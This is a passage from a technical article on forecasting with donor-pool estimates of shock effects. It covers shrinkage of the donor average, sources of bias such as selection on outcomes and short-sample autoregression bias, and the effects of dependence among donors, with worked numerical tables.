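$$\text{risk reduction} = \mu^2 - c^2V - (c\mu-\mu)^2 = 2c\mu^2 - c^2(\mu^2+V).$$

For small $c$ the first term dominates, because it shrinks in proportion to $c$ while the second shrinks in proportion to $c^2$. If $\mu$ is not zero, some fraction of the average therefore lowers the risk, however noisy the average is. Any $c$ between zero and $2\mu^2/(\mu^2+V)$ will do. Setting the derivative $2\mu^2 - 2c(\mu^2+V)$ to zero gives the best fraction, and substituting it back gives the reduction it achieves:

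$$c^* = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+V}, \qquad \text{largest reduction} = \frac{\mu^4}{\mu^2+V} = c^*\mu^2 .$$

At the break-even point, where $V = \mu^2$, adding the whole average leaves the risk unchanged. Adding half of it, the best fraction in this case, lowers the risk by $\mu^2/2$. The variance condition for adding the whole average is therefore equivalent to $c^* > 1/2$. When the condition fails, the best fraction is at most one half but still greater than zero.

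The table continues the example with $\mu = 2$ and $V = 14/n$. Negative entries are increases in risk.

| Donors | $V$ | Reduction, whole average | Reduction, half the average | Best fraction $c^*$ | Reduction, best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −10 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4.67 | −0.67 | 1.83 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
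| 10 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.65 | 0.74 | 2.96 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Partial adjustment makes the largest difference in small pools. With two donors, adding the whole average raises the risk by 3, but adding half of it lowers the risk by 1.25. In general, adding half lowers the risk by $(3\mu^2 - V)/4$, so it helps when $V < 3\mu^2$. It gives a lower risk than adding the whole average when $V > \mu^2/3$, which is still barely true with ten donors in this example.

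Multiplying an estimate by a fraction in this way is an old method called shrinkage. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works through the algebra for the mean of a single variable. He compares an unbiased estimate with a "zero estimator", which corresponds to making no adjustment, and finds the same break-even point and best fraction. His results match the forecasting results exactly because the forecaster is also choosing between estimates of $\mu$.

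Rasmusen also shows that the donor average can be shrunk towards any value, not only zero. An analyst who believes that such news usually costs a firm 3 dollars could shrink it towards $-3$. The weight on the donor average would then be $(\mu+3)^2/\big((\mu+3)^2+V\big)$, and the gain would be large only if the guess was close to $\mu$. Without such a guess, zero is the natural choice in forecasting because it corresponds to the unadjusted forecast.

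*Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2006) derives the same fraction from a different problem, how to combine forecasts from a small model and a larger one that adds some weak predictors. The larger model is the true one, but the error in estimating its extra coefficients can make its forecasts less accurate. The weighted average with the lowest expected squared error gives the larger model a weight of $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of signal (what the extra predictors contribute) to noise (the error added by estimating their coefficients). When the two models are equally accurate, $r$ is 1 and the best forecast is a simple average of both.

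Adding $c\hat\alpha$ is also equivalent to averaging the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts with weights $c$ and $1-c$. With $r = \mu^2/V$, Clark and McCracken's weight is $c^*$.

### What it costs to estimate the fraction

The best fraction depends on $\mu$, which the donors are meant to help estimate. Rasmusen calls the corresponding rule the "oracle estimator" because only an oracle could supply the mean and the variance. He adds that someone who does not know the mean may still have an idea of its size relative to the standard error, and that ratio is enough to calculate the fraction.

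Otherwise the forecaster has to estimate the fraction. The obvious way is to put the donor average itself in place of $\mu$:

$$\hat c = \frac{\hat\alpha^2}{\hat\alpha^2 + V} = \frac{t^2}{1+t^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\hat\alpha}{\sqrt V}.$$

This is a version of an estimator that Thompson proposed in 1968. Hawkins and Han group it with methods that combine a guessed mean with the sample mean and give the guess more weight when the data seem to agree with it. De Luca and Magnus (2021), in *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators*, write the estimate for an observation $x$ with variance 1 as $x$ times $x^2/(a+x^2)$, where $a$ is a constant. Setting $a$ to 1 gives $\hat c$. Clark and McCracken note that the fraction $t^2/(1+t^2)$ also equals their own estimated weight when there is one extra variable.

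For the five ConocoPhillips estimates, with an average of $-4.87$ and an estimated $V$ of 1.2, $\hat c$ is 0.95 and the adjustment shrinks only to $-4.64$ dollars. The choice of fraction has little effect in such a clear case. It matters more in borderline cases, where $\hat c$ is least reliable. The square of the donor average overstates $\mu^2$ by $V$ on average, so $\hat c$ tends to be too large when the effect is small. At the break-even point the best fraction is a half, but the mean of $\hat\alpha^2$ is $2V$, and a donor average whose square equals $2V$ gives a fraction of two thirds.

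One possible remedy is to subtract the excess. This replaces $\hat\alpha^2$ in the numerator with $\hat\alpha^2 - V$ and the denominator with $\hat\alpha^2$, so the adjustment becomes $\hat\alpha - V/\hat\alpha$, which grows without bound in magnitude as the donor average approaches zero. Rasmusen points out that, for normally distributed data, such an estimator has neither a mean nor a variance, and its expected squared error is infinite. A forecaster who wants to use it would at least have to replace negative fractions with zero.

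The next table shows how much estimation raises forecast risk if the donor average is normally distributed around $\mu$ and the forecaster knows $V$. Each entry is the mean squared error around $\mu$, as a multiple of $V$.

| Expected effect in standard errors, $\lvert\mu\rvert/\sqrt V$ | No adjustment | Whole average | Half the average | Best fraction, if known | Estimated fraction $\hat c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
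| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.24 |

If the expected effect is zero, adjusting by the estimated fraction avoids about half of the increase in forecast risk that comes from adjusting by the whole average. At the break-even point, it achieves less than half of the possible reduction in risk. When the expected effect is two or three standard errors from zero, the risk is higher than with the whole average by about a fifth to a quarter of $V$, but still far lower than with no adjustment.

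De Luca and Magnus recall that, when there is only one mean to estimate, the unshrunk estimate is the only one in a broad class of shrinkage rules whose mean squared error never rises above $V$. Every other rule in that class, including any that estimates $c$ from the size of the donor average, therefore has the same drawback and does worse than the whole average for some values of $\mu$. With three or more means, some rules lower the total error whatever the means are, the best known being the James–Stein estimator, but a forecaster with one effect to borrow cannot use that result.

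Clark and McCracken measured how much accuracy is lost by estimating the weight used to average two models' forecasts. They simulated 10,000 sets of quarterly data modelled on US inflation. The small model used only past inflation, and the larger one added either one variable or five. With five extra variables and equally accurate models, the mean squared error of the averaged forecast over 40 quarters was 0.973 times the small model's when the best weight was known and 0.980 times when it was estimated. A fixed weight of one half did about as well as the known best weight, as expected when the two models are equally accurate.

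When the extra variables had no effect, the estimated weight gave errors 0.6 per cent above the small model's with one extra variable and 1.9 per cent above with five. A fixed weight of one half did slightly better, at 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. With stronger predictors, the estimated weight did better than the fixed one. With five extra variables, its errors were 12.2 per cent below the small model's, compared with 11.6 per cent for the larger model alone and 11.1 per cent for the fixed weight.

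These differences are small, partly because the extra variables explained little of inflation. A shock effect can make up a far larger share of forecast risk. The ordering still agrees with the table above. Always using half the average is hard to improve on when the expected effect is within about one standard error of zero, but it shrinks the adjustment too much when the effect is large. Half the average is more accurate than the whole average if $\lvert\mu\rvert$ is below about 1.7 standard errors.

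In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate $V$ from the same few donors, which makes $\hat c$ less reliable than it appears in the table. If the expected effect is fixed and nonzero, this problem fades as more independent donors are added, because $V$ falls towards zero and both the best fraction and its estimate approach 1. The choice of $c$ matters mainly in small pools, where the best value is also hardest to estimate.

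## What the average must be unbiased for

The donor average is biased if the donors' effects differ systematically from the effect expected for the new unit. A larger donor pool lowers the variance of the average but does not reduce this bias.

### Three claims about bias

People who call a donor average "unbiased" may mean any of three things:

1. Each donor's estimate is correct on average for that donor's own effect: $E(\hat\alpha_i \mid \alpha_i) = \alpha_i$.
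2. The donor average is correct on average for the new unit's expected effect: $E(\hat\alpha) = \mu$.
3. The donor average is correct on average for the new unit's actual effect, whatever that turns out to be: $E(\hat\alpha \mid \alpha_0) = \alpha_0$.

The risk formula requires only that the donor average be unbiased for the mean effect, $E(\hat\alpha) = \mu$. The average is not unbiased for the new unit's actual effect unless all units have the same effect. Because the donor average is independent of the new unit, its expected value is the same whether the firm is about to lose 2 dollars or 8. If the expected loss is 5 dollars, the adjustment is on average 3 dollars too large for a firm that loses 2 and 3 dollars too small for one that loses 8.

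Unbiased estimates for the individual donors are not enough either, as in the earlier case of small donor firms and a large new one. They are also not strictly necessary, since errors in opposite directions can cancel across donors. In their proof, Lin and Eck argue that each estimate is unbiased for its donor's effect, and then that the donors and the new unit share one expected effect. The units can differ in other respects, such as the variances of their effects, as Lin and Eck note.

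### How much bias a forecaster can tolerate

With a donor average of mean $m$, the risk reduction is $\mu^2 - V - (m-\mu)^2$. In the running example, $\mu$ is 2 and ten donors give $V = 1.4$, so an unbiased average lowers the risk by 2.6. If the donors' expected effect is 3 instead, the squared bias of 1 cuts the gain to 1.6. The gain vanishes when

$$|m-\mu| = \sqrt{\mu^2 - V},$$

which is 1.61 here. A donor mean of 3.61 or 0.39 would leave the risk unchanged.

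Small pools leave less room for bias. With four donors, $V$ is 3.5 and a bias of 0.71 removes the gain. With unlimited donors, it takes a bias of 2, which is the size of the new unit's expected effect. For a pool of any size, the donors' mean effect must therefore have the same sign as that expected effect and be less than twice as large.

### Donors that differ from the new unit

The most obvious source of bias is a difference in characteristics that influence the effect. In the second version of Lin and Eck's model, the expected effect of unit $i$ is a constant plus $\delta' x_i$, where $x_i$ holds the unit's characteristics in the shock period and $\delta$ their influence. The bias of the simple average is then

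$$E(\hat\alpha) - \mu = \delta'(\bar x - x_0),$$

with $\bar x$ the donors' mean characteristics and $x_0$ the new unit's. The appendix of the 2020 preprint has $n x_0$ in place of $x_0$, which must be a slip. If every donor had exactly the new unit's characteristics, the bias would have to be zero, and the printed formula does not give zero.

Suppose the expected loss is 1 dollar plus 10 cents for each percentage point of a firm's debt ratio. Donors whose debt ratios average 40 per cent have an average expected loss of 5 dollars, but a new firm with a ratio of 10 per cent has an expected loss of 2 dollars. If $V$ is 1.3, as in the share example, the risk reduction from adjusting becomes $4 - 1.3 - 9 = -6.3$. The forecaster would do much better not to adjust, and adding more donors with high debt would not change that.

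Only the difference in means matters here. Two donors with debt ratios of zero and 20 per cent would give an unbiased average for the new firm, although neither resembles it. This depends on the relationship being linear. If losses rise more steeply at high debt, the average of two donors on either side of the new firm will overstate its expected loss. When the relationship is linear, a forecaster can also weight the donors so that their average characteristics match the new unit's.

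Lin and Eck's simulations contain this bias, but it matters little there. They used 25 characteristics, each with a mean of 2 and an influence of about 1. Their settings imply that the expected effect varies across units with a standard deviation of about 10, so with five donors the simple average has an expected squared bias of about 120. This is small compared with the squared mean effect of about 2,700, and the simple average missed by about as much as an average weighted to match the new unit's characteristics (15.9 against 16.8 when the remaining variation was smallest). The two averages' errors could differ much more in an application where characteristics account for most of the effect.

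Donors may also have experienced only part of the event being forecast. Lin and Eck note that two shocks may have hit ConocoPhillips on 9 March 2020, one to the supply of oil and one to demand. They estimated the two separately, with the 2014 OPEC episode as the only supply donor and the four episodes from 2008 as demand donors. The estimates are $-4.21$ and $-5.04$ dollars, which sum to $-9.25$, nearly twice the simple average of all five. If there were two shocks and their effects add up, the simple average estimated only about half of the total effect. Using the sum reduced the error from 5.32 dollars to 0.95. But this close fit is weak evidence for adding the effects, because Lin and Eck introduce the idea after reporting that the simple average fell short, and the supply estimate rests on one episode.

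### Donors chosen for their outcomes

Forecasters usually find donors from memory, and people remember the episodes in which something happened. This makes the donor average too large and makes it look more reliable than it is.

In the running example, the estimates are spread around an expected effect of 2 with a variance of 14. If they are normally distributed and the forecaster leaves out every episode with a negative estimate, perhaps because those episodes did not look like real shocks, about 30 per cent of episodes drop out. The mean of the rest is 3.84, so the bias is 1.84.

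The selection also cuts the variance of the estimates from 14 to 6.9, so ten selected donors have a $V$ of 0.69. Even so, adjusting no longer helps, because the risk reduction is $4 - 0.69 - 3.38$, or about $-0.1$. But the forecaster sees an average of 3.84 with a standard error of 0.83. That is more than four standard errors from zero, so the forecaster would conclude that the variance condition holds easily. Without the selection, the expected effect would have been only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

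This kind of selection also biases the individual estimates. An episode can pass the test because its true effect was large or because noise pushed its estimate up. Noise accounts for 5 of the 14 units of variance, and therefore for 5/14 of the bias. On average, the selected estimates exceed their own donors' true effects by 0.66, and those true effects exceed $\mu$ by 1.18.

Shrinking the adjustment would help a good deal if the forecaster knew how strong the selection was. Adding half of the selected average lowers the risk by 3.8, because half of 3.84 is close to 2. But the estimated fraction from the previous section does not account for the selection. It is about 0.96, because it depends on the apparent precision of the average.

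A better safeguard is to choose donors using facts that were known before their outcomes and are also known for the new unit. For example, a forecaster could use all profit warnings by oil companies since 2000, including those that barely moved the shares, but not the worst days for oil shares, which are selected by outcome. Choosing donors with large shocks is acceptable if "large" describes the news itself, such as the amount of a fine, and the new unit's news is equally large.

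Lin and Eck's own donor pool seems to have been selected partly on information known beforehand and partly on outcomes. They chose the 2008 episodes partly because that year's recession, like the one in 2020, followed an inversion of the yield curve, when short-term interest rates exceed long-term ones. Many days in 2008 would have met that criterion, but the ones they used are famous, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Days when bad financial news left oil shares unmoved are easy to miss. Such a selection would be expected to exaggerate the estimated loss, although the actual fall in March 2020 was larger than in any donor episode. Lin and Eck call it the largest price shock to the company's shares by a wide margin and suggest that a poorly constructed donor pool may explain the forecast error. We cannot tell from a single outcome whether the selection raised or lowered the estimate.

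They also commend earlier comparative studies for discarding suspicious outliers, but this works poorly when the donors have themselves been hit by a shock. In one of those studies, Card estimated how the arrival of Cuban migrants in 1980 affected Miami's labour market by using other southern cities, which had not been through the event. Dropping a donor that has been through a shock because its estimated effect looks odd is selection on the outcome. If a few episodes cause very large losses and most cause small ones, removing the large ones makes the donor average understate the expected loss.

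### Least squares in a short autoregression

Bias can remain even when the donors are well chosen, because each donor's regression includes the previous value of the outcome. A chance rise in one period becomes part of the explanatory variable in the next. That variable is therefore related to past noise but not to current noise, which econometricians call *weak exogeneity*. Pesaran and colleagues state that least squares has a bias of order $1/T$ when regressors are only weakly exogenous, and none when they are strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the noise of every period.

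Kendall's 1954 approximation for the bias of $\hat\phi$ is $-(1+3\phi)/T$ in an autoregression with a constant and one lag. With a true coefficient of 0.9 and thirty days of data, the bias is about $-0.12$, so the estimates average about 0.78. *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2009) gives more accurate approximations for models that also contain other explanatory variables. If all donors have short histories, their estimates share this kind of bias, and averaging does not remove it.

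Lin and Eck's proof overlooks the problem. It treats least squares as unbiased conditional on a set of quantities that includes the donor's true coefficients, its covariates and all its lagged outcomes. But once these are fixed, so is the noise in every period except the last, because the noise is what remains of the outcome after subtracting the known terms. If the donor's sample ends with the shock period, the estimated coefficients $\hat\beta_i$ are then fixed numbers too, and

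$$E(\hat\alpha_i - \alpha_i \mid \text{lagged outcomes and the rest}) = -z_{i,s}'(\hat\beta_i - \beta_i),$$

which is generally not zero. The proof of Lemma 1 takes the same step for the new unit's regression.

The results can hold without this step. They require only that the errors average to zero over all possible samples, without conditioning on the lagged outcomes. Each error $\hat\alpha_i - \alpha_i$ is the error of a one-step forecast in a period without a shock. The results therefore depend on whether forecasts from an estimated autoregression are biased, which is a different question from whether its coefficients are biased.

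### Why the forecasts can be unbiased anyway

Econometricians answered this question for simple autoregressions decades ago. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The exact multi-period mean-square forecast error for the first-order autoregressive model*, credit Malinvaud with the result for a model without a constant and Fuller and Hasza (1980) with the result for a model with one. Fuller and Hasza proved that the forecast bias is zero if it exists and the series is mean-stationary, meaning its expected value is the same in every period. For a one-step forecast with normal noise, the bias exists if there are at least four observations.

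The errors in the coefficients offset each other. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2003) shows that the bias of the constant equals minus the series mean times the bias of $\hat\phi$. For a share with a mean price of 50 dollars, a true $\phi$ of 0.9 and a true constant of 5, the estimates of $\phi$ and the constant average about 0.777 and 11.17. From a price of 50 dollars, the average coefficients still give a forecast of $11.17 + 0.777 \times 50$, or about 50 dollars.

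Pesaran and Timmermann set out the general proof, which uses a symmetry argument. Each outcome is the series mean plus a deviation that depends only on the noise. Reversing the sign of all the noise reverses the sign of every deviation but leaves $\hat\phi$ unchanged, because $\hat\phi$ is a ratio of products of deviations. The forecast error therefore changes sign but keeps its size. If the noise is symmetric, the original and reversed samples are equally likely, so each error is as likely as its opposite and the mean error is zero.

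This argument does not require the model to be correct. Dufour (1985), in *Unbiasedness of Predictions from Estimated Vector Autoregressions*, notes that it holds for a single series even if the forecaster includes the wrong number of lags, and extends it to systems of several series, even if the fitted model omits some of them. Pesaran and Timmermann extend it to series whose persistence or noise variance changes partway through the sample, but show that it generally fails if the mean shifts. Bao (2007), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Forecasts from the Stationary First-Order Autoregressive Model*, finds no forecast bias up to order $1/T$ whatever the distribution of the noise, so symmetry matters little in a stationary series.

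This largely repairs Lin and Eck's result for a donor regression with only a constant and a lagged outcome, provided that the donor's sample ends with the shock period. If the sample continues past that period, the shock enters the later lagged values. Reversing the noise leaves the shock unchanged, so the exact argument no longer applies.

The bias is zero only on average over all possible last values before the shock, so it need not be zero if shocks tend to strike at particular moments. Pesaran and Timmermann show that, for a given last value, a first-order model forecasts too low when the series is above its mean and too high when it is below, because $\hat\phi$ is biased downward and pulls the forecast back towards the mean too quickly. If a share price is 6 dollars below its mean, a coefficient bias of $-0.12$ makes the forecast about 70 cents too high and exaggerates the estimated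 loss by the same amount. Donors that all come from falling markets will have this error in common.

### What covariates change

Lin and Eck's model also contains covariates, such as a market index, which they treat as fixed. The symmetry argument does not apply here, because changing the sign of the noise leaves the index's contribution to the outcome unchanged. The deviations no longer all reverse, so $\hat\phi$ is no longer invariant and the forecast error no longer reverses. The index acts much like a shifting mean, since it moves the expected outcome from period to period.

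How large is the resulting bias? With fixed covariates, ordinary least-squares algebra reduces the bias of the forecast for the shock period to

$$E\big[(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)(y_{i,s-1} - \tilde y_{i,s-1})\big],$$

where $\tilde y_{i,s-1}$ is the previous value that one would predict from the shock period's covariates, using a regression on the donor's ordinary periods. Without covariates, $\tilde y_{i,s-1}$ is just the average of the lagged values, and symmetry makes the whole expression zero. With them, the two values can differ systematically. If the market index falls sharply on the day of the shock, that day's index might go with a previous price of 46 dollars when the actual one was 50.

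If we ignore the covariance between the two factors, a coefficient bias of $-0.12$ and a gap of 4 dollars make the forecast about 50 cents too low, so the estimated loss is 4.50 dollars when the true expected loss is 5. This error adds 0.25 to the mean squared error of the donor average, which is small compared with the $V$ of 1.3 in the share example. $V$ would fall below 0.25 only with more than 26 donors. In pools of ordinary size, a bias of order $1/T$ is therefore a smaller concern than unsuitable donors. *Estimation Bias*, a simulation study of first-order autoregressions without covariates, similarly finds that coefficient bias matters little for point forecasts, though it affects prediction intervals.

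The exact result holds again if the covariates are random and jointly symmetric with the noise, so that reversing both leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Dufour's systems of several series include cases of this kind. But Lin and Eck drew the covariates in their simulations from a skewed distribution, and real shocks often fall on days when the market moved in one particular direction.

Changing the model can also recover symmetry. Cryer, Nankervis and Savin (1990), in *Forecast error symmetry in ARIMA models*, prove that forecast errors are symmetric in regressions where the noise is correlated over time and the previous outcome is not an explanatory variable. In such a model, the covariates affect the outcome directly, not through its previous value, so reversing the sign of the noise reverses the sign of the forecast error even if the covariates are fixed.

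### When the new unit's own forecast is biased

The same biases affect the new unit's regression. As the previous section showed, a forecast whose ordinary part is too high by $b$ on average changes the risk reduction by $-2mb$. Completing the square gives

$$\text{risk reduction} = (\mu-b)^2 - V - \big(m-(\mu-b)\big)^2 .$$

This is the earlier formula with $\mu - b$ in place of $\mu$. The donor average should therefore be unbiased for $\mu - b$, the amount by which the outcome is expected to exceed the unadjusted forecast. If $\mu$ is 2 and the forecast is 1 too low, so that $b = -1$, the ideal donor mean is 3. The average that was biased in the first example now has this mean, and with ten donors it lowers the risk by $9 - 1.4 = 7.6$.

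A bias that all donors share can therefore help. Each donor's estimate is its outcome minus its prediction, so if the donors' predictions are also too high by $b$, their estimates are too low by $b$, and the donor average has a mean of $\mu - b$ without any correction. In the share example, the market index made the donor regressions forecast 50 cents too low, so the donor average was $-4.50$ dollars instead of $-5$. If the new firm's forecast is also 50 cents too low, adding $-4.50$ brings it to the right level.

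The biases cancel only if the new unit's regression has roughly the same bias as the donors'. The histories should be similar in length, the series about equally persistent, and the market conditions similar at the time of the shocks. Lin and Eck used thirty days before the shock for ConocoPhillips and for every donor episode, which helps the biases match. Using three hundred days for the donors and thirty for the new unit would reduce the bias in the donor estimates, so most of the new unit's bias would go uncorrected. But longer donor histories also make the estimates more precise. Bias from the donors' characteristics or from selection does not cancel, because neither affects the new unit's regression.

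### Why averaging differs from merging the data

Using a merged regression to avoid short-sample bias can create another problem. Pesaran and Smith showed in 1995 that if the model includes a lagged outcome and the coefficients differ between units, the merged estimate does not converge to the mean coefficient, even with unlimited data. The average of separate estimates does converge to it, provided that both the number of units and the length of their histories grow.

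Suppose half of the units have a $\phi$ of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, with the same noise variance, and that the merged regression allows each unit its own constant. The mean coefficient is 0.7. In a long history, the variance of unit $i$'s outcome is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi_i^2)$, which is $1.33\sigma^2$ for the less persistent units and $5.26\sigma^2$ for the others. Least squares gives more weight to units whose explanatory variable varies more, so the merged coefficient converges to

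$$\frac{0.5\times1.33 + 0.9\times5.26}{1.33+5.26} = 0.82 .$$

Adding units does not help, because more persistent units always have more variable outcomes. Pesaran and colleagues call this kind of link between a unit's coefficients and its regressors *correlated heterogeneity*. An autoregression produces the link whenever persistence differs across units.

The merged regression can overestimate $\phi$ even if every unit has the same $\phi$. If a covariate such as the oil price affects some firms more than others, a single coefficient leaves part of its effect in the residual. Oil prices change slowly, so this residual is related to last period's oil price and thus to last period's outcome. The estimate of $\phi$ then includes some of the persistence of oil prices.

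Separate regressions avoid both errors because each unit has its own coefficients, but they keep the short-sample bias. Pick and Timmermann also cite Pesaran and Smith for this caveat. In the example with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9, Kendall's approximation gives an average bias of $-0.10$ with thirty periods. The average of the separate estimates therefore approaches about 0.60 as units are added, and approaches the true mean of 0.70 only if the number of periods also grows. With three hundred periods, the average would approach about 0.69, while the merged regression's estimate would still be near 0.82.

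These differences also affect the estimated shock effects when donors are away from their means. If every donor's share price is 6 dollars below its mean before the shock, separate regressions on thirty days of data overestimate the average loss by about 60 cents. Using a merged coefficient of 0.82 underestimates it by about 70 cents. Longer histories reduce the error from separate regressions, but not the error from merging.

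## Independence from the new unit and among the donors

The formula for the risk reduction, $\mu^2 - V$, assumes that the donor average is independent of the new unit. Without that assumption the formula gains a covariance term, which can make the adjustment either more or less useful. Dependence among the donors adds no new term, but it can keep $V$ from falling to zero as the pool grows.

### The covariance term

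In Lin and Eck's proofs, as in the earlier derivation, independence removes $E(\hat\alpha\,u)$ (Lemma 1) and turns $E(\hat\alpha\,\alpha_0)$ into $\mu^2$ (Proposition 3). They justify the step in Proposition 3 by saying that the new unit's effect is independent of the noise, but the step also requires that effect to be independent of the donors' effects. This condition holds because all the effects are independent draws in the model.

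Let $g$ be the outcome minus the unadjusted forecast, so a positive $g$ means that the forecast was too low. In the earlier notation, $g = \alpha_0 - u$. Without assuming independence, the earlier expression for the risk reduction is $2E(\hat\alpha\,g) - E(\hat\alpha^2)$.

If $g$ and $\hat\alpha$ both have mean $\mu$, then $E(\hat\alpha\,g) = \mu^2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\alpha, g)$, and therefore

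$$\text{risk reduction} = \mu^2 - V + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\alpha, g).$$

Independence is sufficient for the earlier formula but not necessary, because the formula only requires the covariance to be zero. A positive covariance lowers the forecast risk further, because the donor average then tends to be high when the unadjusted forecast is too low, and adding it corrects part of the new unit's own deviation. A negative covariance raises the risk.

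The covariance can arise from the new unit's effect, the noise in the forecast period, or the errors in the new unit's estimated coefficients. Lemma 1 leaves out the noise in the forecast period, which is harmless only if the donor average is uncorrelated with that noise.

Adding donors does not by itself shrink the covariance, because the covariance between $g$ and the average of the donors' estimates equals the average of $g$'s covariances with each estimate. In the running example, $\mu$ is 2 and ten donors give $V = 1.4$ and a risk reduction of 2.6. A covariance of $-1.3$ cancels that reduction. Each donor's estimate has a variance of 14, and so does $g$ if the new unit's regression is as precise as the donors'. In that case, a correlation of only $-0.09$ between $g$ and each donor's estimate removes the benefit of the adjustment.

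### A common shock and a rival's loss

Suppose a safety scandal costs each of two airlines either 2 or 8 million dollars in bookings, with equal probability. One airline reports its results a week earlier, so it can serve as a donor, and its loss is known without error. The expected effect is $-5$ and the variance of each loss is 9. The table shows how adjusting by the first airline's loss affects the forecast for the second.

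| Relation between the two losses | Covariance | Risk without adjustment | Risk with adjustment | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 9 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Independent | 0 | 34 | 18 | 16 |
| Always sum to 10 | −9 | 34 | 36 | −2 |

The losses are equal if the scandal puts people off flying altogether. They sum to 10 if the industry's total loss is fixed and passengers who leave one airline book with the other, so that if one loses more than 5, the other loses that much less than 5. The variance condition holds in all three rows, since $V$ is 9 and $\mu^2$ is 25, but the adjustment still raises the risk in the last row.

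A firm's bankruptcy can hurt its competitors or help them. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankruptcy announcement lowers the share value of the bankrupt firm's competitors by 1 per cent on average, and by more in heavily indebted industries. In concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained from a rival's bankruptcy while surviving railroads lost. These are average effects, so they suggest the sign of the covariance but not its size. They do show that a firm in the same industry is not necessarily a good donor for news that is still unfolding.

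A disturbance common to both units can also enter through the noise, and its effect then depends on when it occurs. Suppose it gives one of the ten donors and the new unit a noise covariance of 3 on a single day. If the forecaster wants to predict that day, the risk reduction rises by $2\times3/10 = 0.6$. If that day is instead one of thirty ordinary days to which the new unit's regression fits only a constant, a thirtieth of the disturbance enters the estimated constant, and the risk reduction falls by 0.02.

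### Donors that depend on one another

Lin and Eck allow the donors to depend on each other, and the condition $V < \mu^2$ does survive such dependence. The formula for $V$ does not, because it assumed independent donors. The variance of a sum of $n$ estimates contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. If every pair of true effects has correlation $r$ and the sampling errors are independent, dividing by $n^2$ gives

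$$V = r\tau^2 + \frac{(1-r)\tau^2 + k\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The second term goes to zero as the number of donors grows, but $r\tau^2$ remains. Each effect can be written as the sum of $\mu$, a shared component with variance $r\tau^2$, and a component specific to that donor, and averaging removes only the donor-specific components.

With $\mu = 2$, $\tau^2 = 9$ and $r = 0.5$, this floor is 4.5. Since $\mu^2$ is 4, adding the whole average raises the risk for a new unit that is independent of the donors, however many donors there are. But if the new unit's effect also has a correlation of 0.5 with each donor's, the covariance term adds $2\times4.5 = 9$, and the risk reduction approaches $4 - 4.5 + 9 = 8.5$ as the number of donors grows. This is more than twice the limit of 4 for independent donors. The table uses $k\sigma^2 = 5$, as before.

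| Donors | All units independent | Donors correlated, new unit independent | Donors and new unit all correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2.88 | 6.13 |
| 10 | 2.6 | −1.45 | 7.55 |
| No limit | 4 | −0.5 | 8.5 |

The average of a large correlated pool approaches $\mu$ plus the common component. This sum predicts a new unit better than $\mu$ alone if the unit has the same component. For any other new unit, the component is an error that adding donors does not reduce. Adding part of the average still lowers the risk in that case. With unlimited donors, the best fraction is $4/(4+4.5) = 0.47$, which lowers the risk by 1.9.

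Donors from a single past crisis are the typical example of donors that share a component the new unit lacks. With five donors from five unrelated crises, $V$ is 2.8 and the adjustment lowers the risk by 1.2, but with fifty donors from one crisis, $V$ is 4.69 and the adjustment raises the risk by 0.69.

The forecaster cannot see this problem in the donor estimates, because the common component moves them all together and adds nothing to their spread. With ten correlated donors, the sample variance of the estimates averages 9.5, which gives an estimated $V$ of 0.95 when the true value is 5.45. The standard error of the average then appears to be about 1 instead of 2.3. The spread gives the right answer only if the new unit has the same common component, because the relevant error is then the average's distance from the sum of $\mu$ and that component.

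Lin and Eck's conclusion about large donor pools depends on their assumption that effects are independent. However, it would also hold if each donor were correlated with only a few others, because the average correlation would then fall to zero as the pool grew. Pesaran and colleagues also require independence or weak dependence across units for forecasts from merged data to be optimal, and they treat strong dependence as a sign that the model omits common factors. Adding a market index to every regression may remove part of a common component, but probably not the part specific to a type of event.

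### The equivalent number of independent donors

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for a decision maker who consults several experts with correlated errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For $n$ sources with equal variances and a common correlation $\rho$, that number is

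$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives for groups of equally correlated experts. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) gives the matching result that the variance of the average cannot fall below $\rho$ times the variance of one forecast.

For donors, $\rho$ is the correlation between their estimates, which is lower than the correlation between their true effects because each estimate has its own sampling error. In the example it is $4.5/14 = 0.32$. Ten donors are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of donors is worth more than 3.1. The variance condition required more than 3.5, so adding donors to this pool can never meet it. An eleventh donor adds only 0.04 of an independent one. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters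 Do You Really Have?*, describe the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

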